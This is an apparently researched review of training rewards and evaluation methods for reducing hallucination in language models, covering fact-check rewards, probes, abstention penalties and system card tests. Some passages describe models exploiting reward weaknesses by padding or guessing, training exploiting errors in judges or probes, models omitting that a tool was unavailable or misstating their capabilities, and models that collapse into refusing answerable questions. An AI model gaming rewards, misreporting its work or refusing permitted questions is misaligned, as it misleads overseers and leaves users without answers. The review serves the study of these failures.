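The replication is more informative about the reward's weaknesses. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 for precision and zero for relevance. The relevance bonus is at most 0.1, so a useful answer with a precision of 0.80 would score at most 0.90 in total and still lose. This model had trained without the relevance term, but adding it in a second run made no measurable difference.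 The reward permits padding, but this short run doesn't show that it taught the model to pad. About 36% of the second model's biographies contained true but irrelevant claims, and the other models that wrote long answers produced such claims at least as often.

### Errors that survive claim-by-claim checking

After Meta's training, 31.9% of claims were still rated unsupported, even though a checker with search results had read every claim in every training answer. Some of these ratings are the checker's mistakes. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If the same rates applied to Meta's results, the share of unsupported claims would have fallen from about 37% to 23%, instead of from 55% to 32%, a smaller but still substantial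 improvement. These figures are rough because the rates come from other models' answers.

A graded reward would leave some errors even with a perfect checker. Meta's trained model averaged 29 supported claims out of about 40, so adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above roughly 70%. The model would therefore gain by adding claims with a 75% chance of being right, even though one in four of them would be wrong. The scoring rule causes these errors, so giving the evaluator better evidence wouldn't prevent them.

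These rewards are also limited by what the model knows. When the Washington model had to answer every PopQA question, it got 20.6% right after training, compared with 20.2% before. For most of the questions it got wrong, the best any evaluator could teach it was to abstain. Wang and colleagues found that almost every closed-book biography contained at least one unsupported claim, whichever of their rewards they used, and they attribute this to gaps in the models' knowledge.

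The original results from Meta and Washington still suggest that evaluators' inability to check facts contributed to hallucination in these models. Neither team gave its model any documents, yet the share of unsupported claims fell by about 40% in both cases, with few or no correct facts lost. This conclusion is less secure because two later projects failed to reproduce the gains, and because the Meta and Washington teams both changed the evaluator's question along with its evidence. A cleaner test would ask the Washington team's checker the same yes-or-no question about factual errors but take away its documents. If hallucination fell nearly as much, the improvement would have come mainly from asking the evaluator about accuracy rather than from letting it look things up.

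## Rewards drawn from the model's own knowledge

Several projects come close to that test by training models with rewards based on what the model has already learned, without any search during training. But developers often checked that knowledge against outside sources beforehand.

### Schulman's argument

The reasoning behind such rewards comes from the 2023 talk in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed hallucination partly on demonstrations of unfamiliar facts. According to The Decoder, Schulman compared a language model to a graph of facts learned from its original training text. Later training on demonstrations mostly teaches the model how to use those facts. If the model has already learned the genre of *Star Wars*, a demonstration that gives the genre trains it to state facts it has learned. But if it has never come across the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, a demonstration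 that gives the title trains it to produce one anyway. The people who write demonstrations can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a similar argument with probabilities. Let h be something the writer knew and the model doesn't, and let x be what the writer wrote. The best a model can do at imitating the writer is to produce x with probability

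P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h),

where the sum runs over every possible h. Drawing an answer from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as if the guess were known to be right. Suppose a model gives the title *Solo* a probability of 30% and spreads the rest over other titles. If it perfectly imitates a writer who knew the title, it will name the wrong film 70% of the time and never express doubt.

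Schulman thinks that models can tell whether they know the answer, at least for simple questions. Demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so. Goldberg (2023) explains in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that reinforcement learning should help because it scores the model on its own answers, and most invented answers are wrong, so inventing them loses points in the long run. Goldberg adds that the reward for abstaining has to fall between the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one, and that the model has to output "I don't know" occasionally before training so that there is something to reward.

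The argument still depends on an evaluator that can recognise wrong answers. Schulman acknowledged that raters often lack the information to check a claim, and that a reward model trained on rankings doesn't learn how much better one answer is than another. The argument therefore only partly competes with the rater-limited hypothesis. On this account, demonstrations create the habit of guessing, but poor evaluation may explain why feedback training fails to remove it.

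One reader of Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT hallucinated less after training on demonstrations alone than after feedback training, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. The figures are also a poor test of Schulman's argument, which is about facts the model has to recall, because they come from tasks where the request contained the necessary facts.

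### Unfamiliar facts in training

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about demonstrations directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2 a large set of short factual questions, each 170 times with varying prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then trained the model on sets of equal size containing different shares of unknown facts.

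The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them made it worse at other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has learned its whole training set should score about 44% if the set contains only known facts and about 29% if it contains only unknown ones.

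The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After 50 passes through a training set of unknown facts, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably got right before, compared with 98.4% after the same amount of training on well-known facts. But stopping at the point of best performance, typically after five to ten passes, avoided nearly all of this harm because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in training also helps. Schulman's mechanism is therefore real, but how much hallucination it causes depends on how long developers train on demonstrations.

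*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a model can learn to say "I don't know" more often as test questions become less familiar. The team trained Llama 2 on trivia questions, replacing the answers to unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". When they instead placed the same number of these replies at random, the model used the phrase equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The model must therefore have had some internal sign of what it didn't know, which the first kind of training linked to saying "I don't know".

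Reinforcement learning could use the same sign. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. When they also deducted 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions, and when they deducted nothing for abstaining, it increasingly abstained. With no deduction for abstaining, guessing scores better on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%.

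Reward models have the same weakness as the models they score. When a claim is unfamiliar, a reward model tends to fall back on the score that unfamiliar claims usually had in its training data. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on answers from GPT-3.5, which had knowledge that Llama 2 lacked, and it learned to overrate unfamiliar claims. They trained another, which they called a conservative reward model, on Llama 2's own answers. Unfamiliar claims in those answers were mostly false, so it learned to give them low scores.

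| Training of Llama 2 | Precision, biographies | Precision, plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The fact-checker FActScore labelled the answers for both reward models, so neither had better-checked data. The difference arose because one reward model could apply those checks to new claims better. This is unusually direct support for the explanation that the reward model loses the evaluators' factual judgments, although Llama 2 is now several generations old.

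### A checklist of facts the model can state

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, developed a reward at Baidu that aims to make a model state more of what it knows and less of what it doesn't. They call the method KLCF. All of its searching takes place before reinforcement learning begins:

1. The base model, meaning the version with only its original training, answers each of about 13,000 questions eight times.
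2. Other models extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia, much as FActScore does, marking each as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
3. Software gathers the supported claims for each question, removes duplicates and minor points, and keeps about 11 as a checklist.
4. The team trains a truthfulness reward model on the supported and refuted claims. It reads a claim and estimates from memory how likely it is to be true.

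The checklist therefore contains only facts that the base model stated at least once and that Wikipedia supports. During reinforcement learning, a program compares each new answer with the checklist and the truthfulness model scores the answer's claims, both without looking anything up.

The factual part of the reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

- Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly.
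- Precision is the share stated correctly among the checklist facts that the answer either states or contradicts.
- Truthfulness is the average score that the truthfulness model gives to all the answer's claims.

Suppose the checklist has 11 facts, and an answer gets six right, contradicts one and omits four. Its recall is 6/11, or 0.55, and its precision is 6/7, or 0.86. If its claims average 0.90 for truthfulness, its total is about 0.80 under the main model's weights (a quarter each for recall and precision, and half for truthfulness). An answer with no claims would score zero on all three, so the model can't score well by avoiding claims. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalise excessive length and bad formatting.

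### How KLCF compares with live fact-checks

Li and colleagues also trained the same models with FActScore as a live reward. The table covers two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the base model and one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. The last two columns show averages over three tests of long answers. Recall is again capped at 100%, here with a target of 32 or 64 supported claims.

| Starting model and reward | Precision, biographies | Precision, other tests (calculated) | Recall, other tests (calculated) |
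|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no further training | 46.8% | 47.4% | 50.5% |
| Base, live fact-checks | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.3% |
| Base, model's own estimate of truth | 52.0% | 54.1% | 28.5% |
| Base, checklist only | 48.8% | 45.4% | 55.0% |
| Base, truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 67.0% | 41.5% |
| Base, full KLCF | 61.2% | 53.5% | 58.4% |
| Imitation model, no further training | 48.7% | 52.6% | 34.8% |
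| Imitation model, live fact-checks | 57.6% | 59.3% | 34.0% |
| Imitation model, live fact-checks and a reward for more claims | 53.9% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| Imitation model, own confidence | 52.7% | 54.9% | 34.9% |
| Imitation model, full KLCF | 55.7% | 58.8% | 51.7% |

When training started from the base model, KLCF beat live fact-checks on every measure. When it started from the imitation model, live fact-checks gave slightly higher precision, but KLCF gave much higher recall. Most of the recall gap closed when the fact-check reward also favoured making more claims, so the gap depended more on what the reward measured than on the source of the evidence.

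The KLCF reward combines a checklist with a truthfulness model. Training with the checklist alone made answers more complete but no more accurate. Training with the truthfulness model alone raised precision by about 20 points, but a GPT-4.1 judge seldom preferred the resulting answers to the base model's.

The base model's result with the live fact-check is suspiciously weak. The truthfulness model learned to imitate a check against Wikipedia, so there is no obvious reason for it to be a much better guide than an actual check. Li and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than the live fact-check. The large Qwen model that verified the claims for KLCF also graded the tests, which may have favoured KLCF too. The figures are good evidence that a reward without live search can match one with it, but weak evidence that it is better.

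In one published example, an ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-14B got the lawyer Amal Clooney's birthday, Oxford college and American law school wrong. After KLCF training, it got all three right, in a much longer answer. The training questions didn't overlap with the test set, so the model had probably already stored these facts and the training brought them out.

### Reading the model's activations

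A reward can also come from a language model's activations, the arrays of numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something about the text, such as whether a claim is false. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own mistakes.

To create training data for the probes, Gemma wrote long answers to questions from a set of about 20,000, and Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and used web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated. One probe learned to find claims in the text, and another learned to predict Gemini's label from Gemma's activations. On claims held back from training, the second probe ranked a random hallucinated claim above a random supported one 94% of the time.

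When this probe flags a claim, the system asks Gemma in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Gemini graded a sample of these responses, and two more probes were trained to predict its grades, one for retractions and one for corrections. The reward in reinforcement learning was their scores multiplied by Gemma's own ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic. To make it harder for the model to exploit errors in the probes, the team ran them on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose activations the training couldn't change.

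The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma, but most of that reduction required the probes to keep running after training:

| Source of the reduction | Share of original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model's answers, without probes | 10% |
| More careful writing after corrections appear in the text | 35% |
| The corrections and retractions themselves | 13% |

The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and its own corrections inserted into the text, already achieved a reduction of about 31%. Training alone achieved 10%, far below the roughly 40% that the Meta and Washington teams reported with live fact-checks. The comparison is loose because the models differ and Goodfire rewarded handling flagged claims well, not writing an accurate answer in the first place. The trained model still made about 63 claims per answer, so the 10% reduction didn't come from making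 fewer claims.

Prasad and colleagues didn't train a version with Gemini's live checks as the reward, so there is no direct comparison on the same model. They estimate that such checks would have cost about $344,000 over 300 training steps, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. Gemini also graded the final results. The team audited its labels by hand, but the probes may still have learned some of its mistakes.

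### Was outside checking unnecessary, or just done earlier?

These results have two reasonable interpretations. One is that the model already had enough information to judge its own claims, and training only needed to reward it for using that information. The other is that outside checking was just as important, but the developers did it once, in advance, and stored the results in a checklist, a reward model or a probe. Luo and colleagues did much the same when they used web searches to label reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable.

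The second interpretation describes what the teams did. While preparing their data, Li and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-14B's claims against Wikipedia and found no support for about a fifth of them. Without that check, many of those claims could have ended up on the checklists. Goodfire needed Gemini's labels to train its probes.

But the outside labels may have added less than this suggests. On a balanced set of true and false claims, Li and colleagues' truthfulness model was right 83.5% of the time. The base model, given a few examples but no training on the labels, was right 81.0% of the time. The model could therefore judge these claims almost as well before it was trained on Wikipedia's verdicts.

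Rewards that use no outside labels are a purer control. In the table above, training on the base model's own estimate of truth raised precision by more than live fact-checks did on the three long-answer tests, though recall fell sharply. For the imitation model, training on confidence raised precision by 2.3 points, about a third of the gain from live fact-checks, without losing recall. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs ranked by confidence gave much of the benefit of training on fact-checked pairs for biographies, but less for medical questions.

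Goodfire's results are harder to interpret. The probes were better at choosing among Gemma's corrections than Gemma was when asked to rate them from 1 to 10. With 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Prasad and colleagues see this as a sign that the activations contain a judgment that Gemma can't express in its output. But the probes were trained on Gemini's grades and Gemma wasn't, so the grades could explain some of the difference.

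The missing experiment would run KLCF with the untrained base model as the truthfulness judge and an unverified checklist. The base model's 81% accuracy suggests that much of the gain might remain. But reinforcement learning can exploit the judge's errors, and a small difference in average accuracy could hide a large difference in how often judges make those errors.

These results strengthen the conclusion about the rater-limited hypothesis from Tian and colleagues' experiments. Raters' inability to check facts may be a real weakness of ordinary feedback, but outside evidence may not be the only way to fix it.

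### False beliefs held with confidence

A reward based on a model's confidence cannot correct an error that the model makes with high confidence. If a model gives the same wrong birth year for a politician every time, rewarding confidence reinforces that answer.

Verifying claims beforehand only partly solves this. If all eight of the base model's sampled answers give the wrong year, the correct year can't appear on a KLCF checklist, because the checklist includes only facts that the model stated. The wrong year won't appear either, so an answer that repeats it doesn't contradict the checklist. Only the truthfulness model could then catch the error, but it began as the same network and may well share the mistake. It might have learned from a refuted claim about that politician, but Wikipedia refuted only about 4% of the claims collected from the 14-billion-parameter model, and the team left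 out the 17% that Wikipedia could neither support nor refute.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce the base model's mistakes and describe this as a trade-off between honesty and correctness. The training brings a model's statements closer to its beliefs, which makes the statements more accurate only where the beliefs are right.

Goodfire's results give a rough idea of how many errors go undetected. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Gemma properly corrected 22% of those and retracted another 36%, so out of every 100 hallucinations, it replaced about 12 with the right fact, withdrew about 20 and left 68 unresolved. The probes had missed 44 of those 68. Some of the 44 may be false beliefs that look just like knowledge in the activations, while others may be doubtful claims that scored just below the threshold for a flag. The published figures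 don't separate the two, but lowering the threshold could catch only the doubtful claims.

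## Short-answer training with perfect checking

Every evaluator described so far misses some false claims, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining hallucination those misses cause. Short factual questions with known answers largely avoid this problem, because an evaluator given the right answer catches nearly every error. If raters' inability to check facts were the only cause of hallucination, training on such questions should end hallucination on them.

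Kalai and colleagues give reasons to expect otherwise. They argue that a model's original training produces errors for statistical reasons, that guessing raises scores on most tests, and that developers build models to do well on those tests.

### Errors before any feedback

In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that even error-free text would leave it making errors, by comparing writing with an easier task. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of random false ones and asks the model to sort them. The model can do this by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. If it sorts badly, it must also write badly:

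error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here m is the share of statements the model sorts wrongly, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses it could give. δ measures miscalibration, which here means the gap between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and how often those responses occur in the training text.

If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, a model that spreads its guesses evenly gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, right or wrong, and m is 0.5. There are two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones, and δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

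A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text usually gives a date, the model's δ is close to 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. Pretraining discourages a large δ, because a model with one could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities. Pretraining is therefore likely to produce hallucination, but later training could in principle remove it.

Missing facts don't explain every error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models are notorious for inventing references even though books and articles tend to be mentioned in many places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

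### Perfect checking can still reward guessing

With a catch rate of 1, the earlier threshold formula simplifies to

p* = (a + c) / (1 + c),

where a is the reward for abstaining and c is the penalty for a wrong answer. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above p*.

| Right answer | Abstaining | Wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
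| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.90 |

In the second row, wrong answers lose a point, but guessing is still the better strategy because abstaining loses a point too. The incentive to guess depends on the difference between the two penalties.

As with Meta's graded reward, even a sensible rule leaves some errors. Only a threshold close to 1 would eliminate them, but the model would then withhold many right answers.

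Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that multiple-choice tests reward guessing even by a model with no relevant knowledge, since a random choice is sometimes right.

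### Do benchmark scores shape training?

This premise is the weakest, because developers don't have to train on a benchmark's scoring rule, and many rewards in earlier sections weren't based on one. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores guide the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, so developers are less likely to keep a change that lowers accuracy.

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, is used to illustrate this. Each of four commercial models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The table shows the results before and after adding this step. The last column is right answers minus wrong ones, so the errors can be calculated.

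| Model | Right | Wrong (calculated) | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

The step removed about two-thirds of the errors in three models and a third in the fourth, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four. The scoring rule can therefore change which system looks better, though this result doesn't show how often developers have turned down such improvements. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. It makes far fewer errors because it abstains more, so OpenAI evidently doesn't judge models by accuracy alone.

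In a talk about the original paper by Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but don't separate them empirically.

Better search and larger models won't make the scoring rule irrelevant, Kalai and colleagues argue, because some questions have no discoverable answer.

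*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a more basic objection, arguing that a language model cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. If so, rewarding abstention would only teach it to say "I don't know" when a question's wording resembles earlier cases. The SimpleQA experiment partly supports this. When the instructions offered 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for an error, all four models scored worse without the consistency step than they would have by never answering. But the success of that step counts against the objection, because it shows that inconsistency among a model's answers is a usable sign of ignorance. Kang and colleagues' experiments with "I don't know" replies also count against it.

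### The same grader with two rewards

A training experiment can avoid the dispute about benchmarks by changing the reward directly. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. One version received 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other received the same rewards, except that abstaining earned 0.

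Suppose one sampled answer says "I don't know" and another is wrong. Under the right-or-wrong reward both get −1, so training favours neither. Under the three-valued reward, abstaining scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, abstaining falls below the average and becomes less likely. The model can therefore learn to abstain on some questions and not others.

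The team trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two sets whose questions require combining several facts (HotpotQA and MuSiQue). The table gives averages over all four.

| Model | Training | Wrong | Right | Abstained (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents | None | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| | Right or wrong | 70.6% | 28.6% | 0.8% |
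| | Three-valued | 12.9% | 18.6% | 68.5% |
| Llama, no documents | None | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% |
| | Right or wrong | 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 20.5% | 31.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, retrieved documents | None | 46.5% | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| | Right or wrong | 50.1% | 47.9% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 14.6% | 37.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama, retrieved documents | None | 54.1% | 37.7% | 8.2% |
| | Right or wrong | 47.7% | 52.2% | 0.1% |
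| | Three-valued | 18.8% | 44.4% | 36.8% |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward increased hallucination in three of the four settings, even though the grader had the correct answers. Without documents, Llama stopped abstaining altogether and gave wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it no longer declined. This is strong evidence that good checking alone doesn't prevent hallucination.

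Changing only the reward for abstaining cut wrong answers by 61% to 82% relative to the right-or-wrong version. Most of the fall came from abstention, but the models abstained more often on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. For Llama without documents, the three-valued version gave 42.8 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 5.7 points fewer right ones. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have reduced right answers by about 18 points.

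With the three-valued reward, giving Llama documents raised its right answers from 31.0% to 44.4% but lowered its wrong answers only from 20.5% to 18.8%. Once the model had learned to abstain, documents mostly replaced "I don't know" with the right answer. This suggests that when the reward punishes guessing, a model that lacks the knowledge to answer abstains more often than it hallucinates.

Wei and colleagues also selected CRAG questions that almost no version of Llama could answer, even with documents. The three-valued version abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the right-or-wrong version got nearly all of them wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model can't tell when it doesn't know the answer.

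Imitation taught the same behavior less reliably. The team trained another version of Llama to copy "I don't know" for questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. That version abstained on 91.3% of a set of grade-school math problems, which were far from its training data. The version trained with the three-valued reward abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

These gains may be smaller in more capable models. On CRAG with documents, training reduced wrong answers from 45.1% to 21.5% in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 27.1% to 18.2% in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

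### Why some errors remain

Without documents, 40% of the answers that Llama still attempted were wrong. Some wrong answers are expected, because the scoring rule favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5. But on MuSiQue the model got 16.0% of questions wrong and only 8.2% right. It would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, so it must have overestimated its chances. The model had trained only on CRAG, and perfect checking there didn't teach it to judge accurately what it knew on other datasets.

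The team also trained Llama with different rewards for abstaining, which allows a rough test of the threshold formula. These results are for CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold (calculated) | Abstained | Wrong | Right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

Abstention rises with the threshold, as the formula predicts. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. The next increase reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. The most doubtful answers were evidently the easiest to identify. At the highest threshold, 15.8% of answers were still wrong.

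### Rewarding stated confidence

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing errors too heavily can also lead a model to gradually start refusing every question, including those it can answer. This can happen when answering every question would lose points on average. If the model's tendency to answer depends partly on something all questions share, those losses make it less likely to answer the easy ones too.

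The usual penalty for drifting from the original model does not prevent this, because the reward's effect on the tendency to answer and the pull back towards the original are both proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. As P falls towards zero, both fade and the model gets stuck almost never answering. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress.

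GRPO adds a further distortion because it rescales rewards within each group. When the model answers so rarely that each group contains at most one answer, the size of the penalty no longer matters. A penalty of 4.5, intended to set a threshold of 0.82, then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, which sets a threshold of 0.5.

Che and colleagues' alternative is to have the model always answer and state its confidence s, a number from 0 to 1. The confidence part of the reward is the Brier score,

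1 − (Y − s)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.79 on average if it states 0.7, but only 0.70 if it claims certainty. Honest confidence therefore scores best. A separate reward for being right is also necessary, because a model could otherwise earn a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The developer sets the threshold only after training, and the system withholds answers whose stated confidence is below it.

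In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the ordinary penalty made the model stop answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. Training on stated confidence instead increased the share of questions answered and improved both accuracy and calibration. The theory behind this collapse into abstention relies on simplified models, and a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. TruthRL avoided the collapse with a milder penalty of 1. After training with the three-valued reward, its models abstained on 24% to 66% of CRAG questions.

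### Penalties still depend on checking

TruthRL's right-or-wrong version shows that checking isn't sufficient, but this doesn't make checking unnecessary. If an evaluator never notices errors, every answer earns 1, whatever the official penalty for errors. Abstaining is then better than answering on every question or on none, depending on whether it earns more than 1. This kind of reward can't teach a model to abstain only when it is likely to be wrong unless something distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

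Partial checking may not be enough either. TruthRL uses the same three-valued reward as the earlier example, where abstaining can score higher than guessing only if the evaluator catches more than half of the errors. Partial checking also distorts stated confidence. If an evaluator catches 40% of errors, a model with a 30% chance of being right will appear to be right 72% of the time, and training with the Brier score will teach it to state a confidence of 0.72.

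Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a simple rule-based one, though they didn't test a grader that overlooks errors. With the rule-based grader, Llama got 3.6% of CRAG questions wrong and essentially none right, so it abstained on about 96%. This is probably because the rules rejected right answers in unexpected wording. Under the three-valued reward, if a grader rejects half of all right answers, abstaining is at least as good as answering, even for a model that is certain. The same reward therefore led to either selective abstention or abstention on almost every question, depending on the quality of the checking.

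A weakness in either checking or scoring can hide the effect of improving the other. The checking does not have to come from a person or a search engine, since training on a model's own consistency also reduced hallucination in some of the earlier experiments.

### How far this applies to long answers

A short question usually calls for one claim, and the grader has a reference answer. A biography may contain 30 claims, and the grader has no complete list of correct ones. The model can abstain from a claim by leaving it out, but a rater may then consider the answer incomplete.

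Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they acknowledge that counting degrees of error would be natural. The simpler rule penalizes long answers heavily, as the yes-or-no reward would without its drift penalty. If a biography makes 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, it has a 55% chance of being free of errors, so at a threshold of 0.75 the model should refuse to write it.

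Scoring each claim separately avoids this, but the fact-checkers available to judge individual claims make many more mistakes than a grader with an answer key.

Some evidence suggests that the incentive works similarly for biographies and short answers. Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington used a yes-or-no reward that removed most of the false claims from biographies. The same reward cut wrong answers to short questions from 60.6% to 27.6%, mostly because the model declined to answer more often. Their checker had documents in both cases, so the result doesn't show how the reward would work with raters who can't look anything up.

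## Commercial assistants with and without browsing

Most of the training experiments so far used models much smaller than commercial assistants. Much of the evidence on commercial assistants comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. OpenAI has measured factual errors sometimes with browsing on and sometimes with it off. A drop in errors from one model to the next reflects changes in the model itself when browsing is off, but when it is on, the newer model may also have become better at finding and reading documents.

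Neither comparison isolates the effect of better checking. OpenAI changes many things between models and discloses few of them, so these figures are better evidence of how much hallucination remains than of what causes it.

### Errors that users had noticed

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model released in September 2026, two months before GPT-6.2. Its factuality test uses ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI measures how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that allow little reasoning, and was much less likely to repeat the flagged errors. OpenAI warns that the error rates are far higher than in ordinary use, because these conversations are especially likely to cause hallucination.

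This test includes only conversations in which the user noticed and flagged an error. It can also count mistakes the user missed in those conversations, but it probably under-represents unnoticed errors, which are the ones the rater-limited hypothesis is about.

The test may also favour new models. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. The new model will get only 10% of the old model's missed questions wrong, while the old model may well repeat its mistakes. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) somewhat resemble this, as GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often.

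OpenAI has continued to use the test since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, list it as the only test under hallucinations.

### Errors about the model itself

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark". OpenAI gives no scores for Claude or Gemini. The benchmark seems to measure false claims about what the model can do, not about the world. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the ratio of the two scores roughly matches OpenAI's claim elsewhere in the announcement that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities.

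Even these numbers are uncertain. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the announcement that OpenAI changed the scores to 2% and 9.4% shortly after publication and later changed them back. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points, about as large as Astra's whole score. Astra did better in both versions, by a factor of 2.9 with the original scores and 4.7 with the changed ones.

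Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card omits even the number of test items. A score of 4.2% would have a standard error of about two percentage points with 100 items and about 0.2 with 10,000. Without knowing the number of items, outsiders can't tell whether noise could explain the change.

In another test, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. It then counted how often the model's final message failed to mention that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as Astra. The test resembles ordinary hallucination because the model lacks the documents it needs and can either admit this or continue anyway.

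However, a rater could score this test without knowing anything about the subject of the task, because they only need to check whether the model admits that it couldn't search. Similarly, a rater with a list of the model's tools could catch many false claims about its capabilities. Developers could train a model to avoid both errors using raters who can't check facts about the world. Astra's large improvements on these tests therefore provide little evidence about whether raters' inability to check facts causes hallucination.

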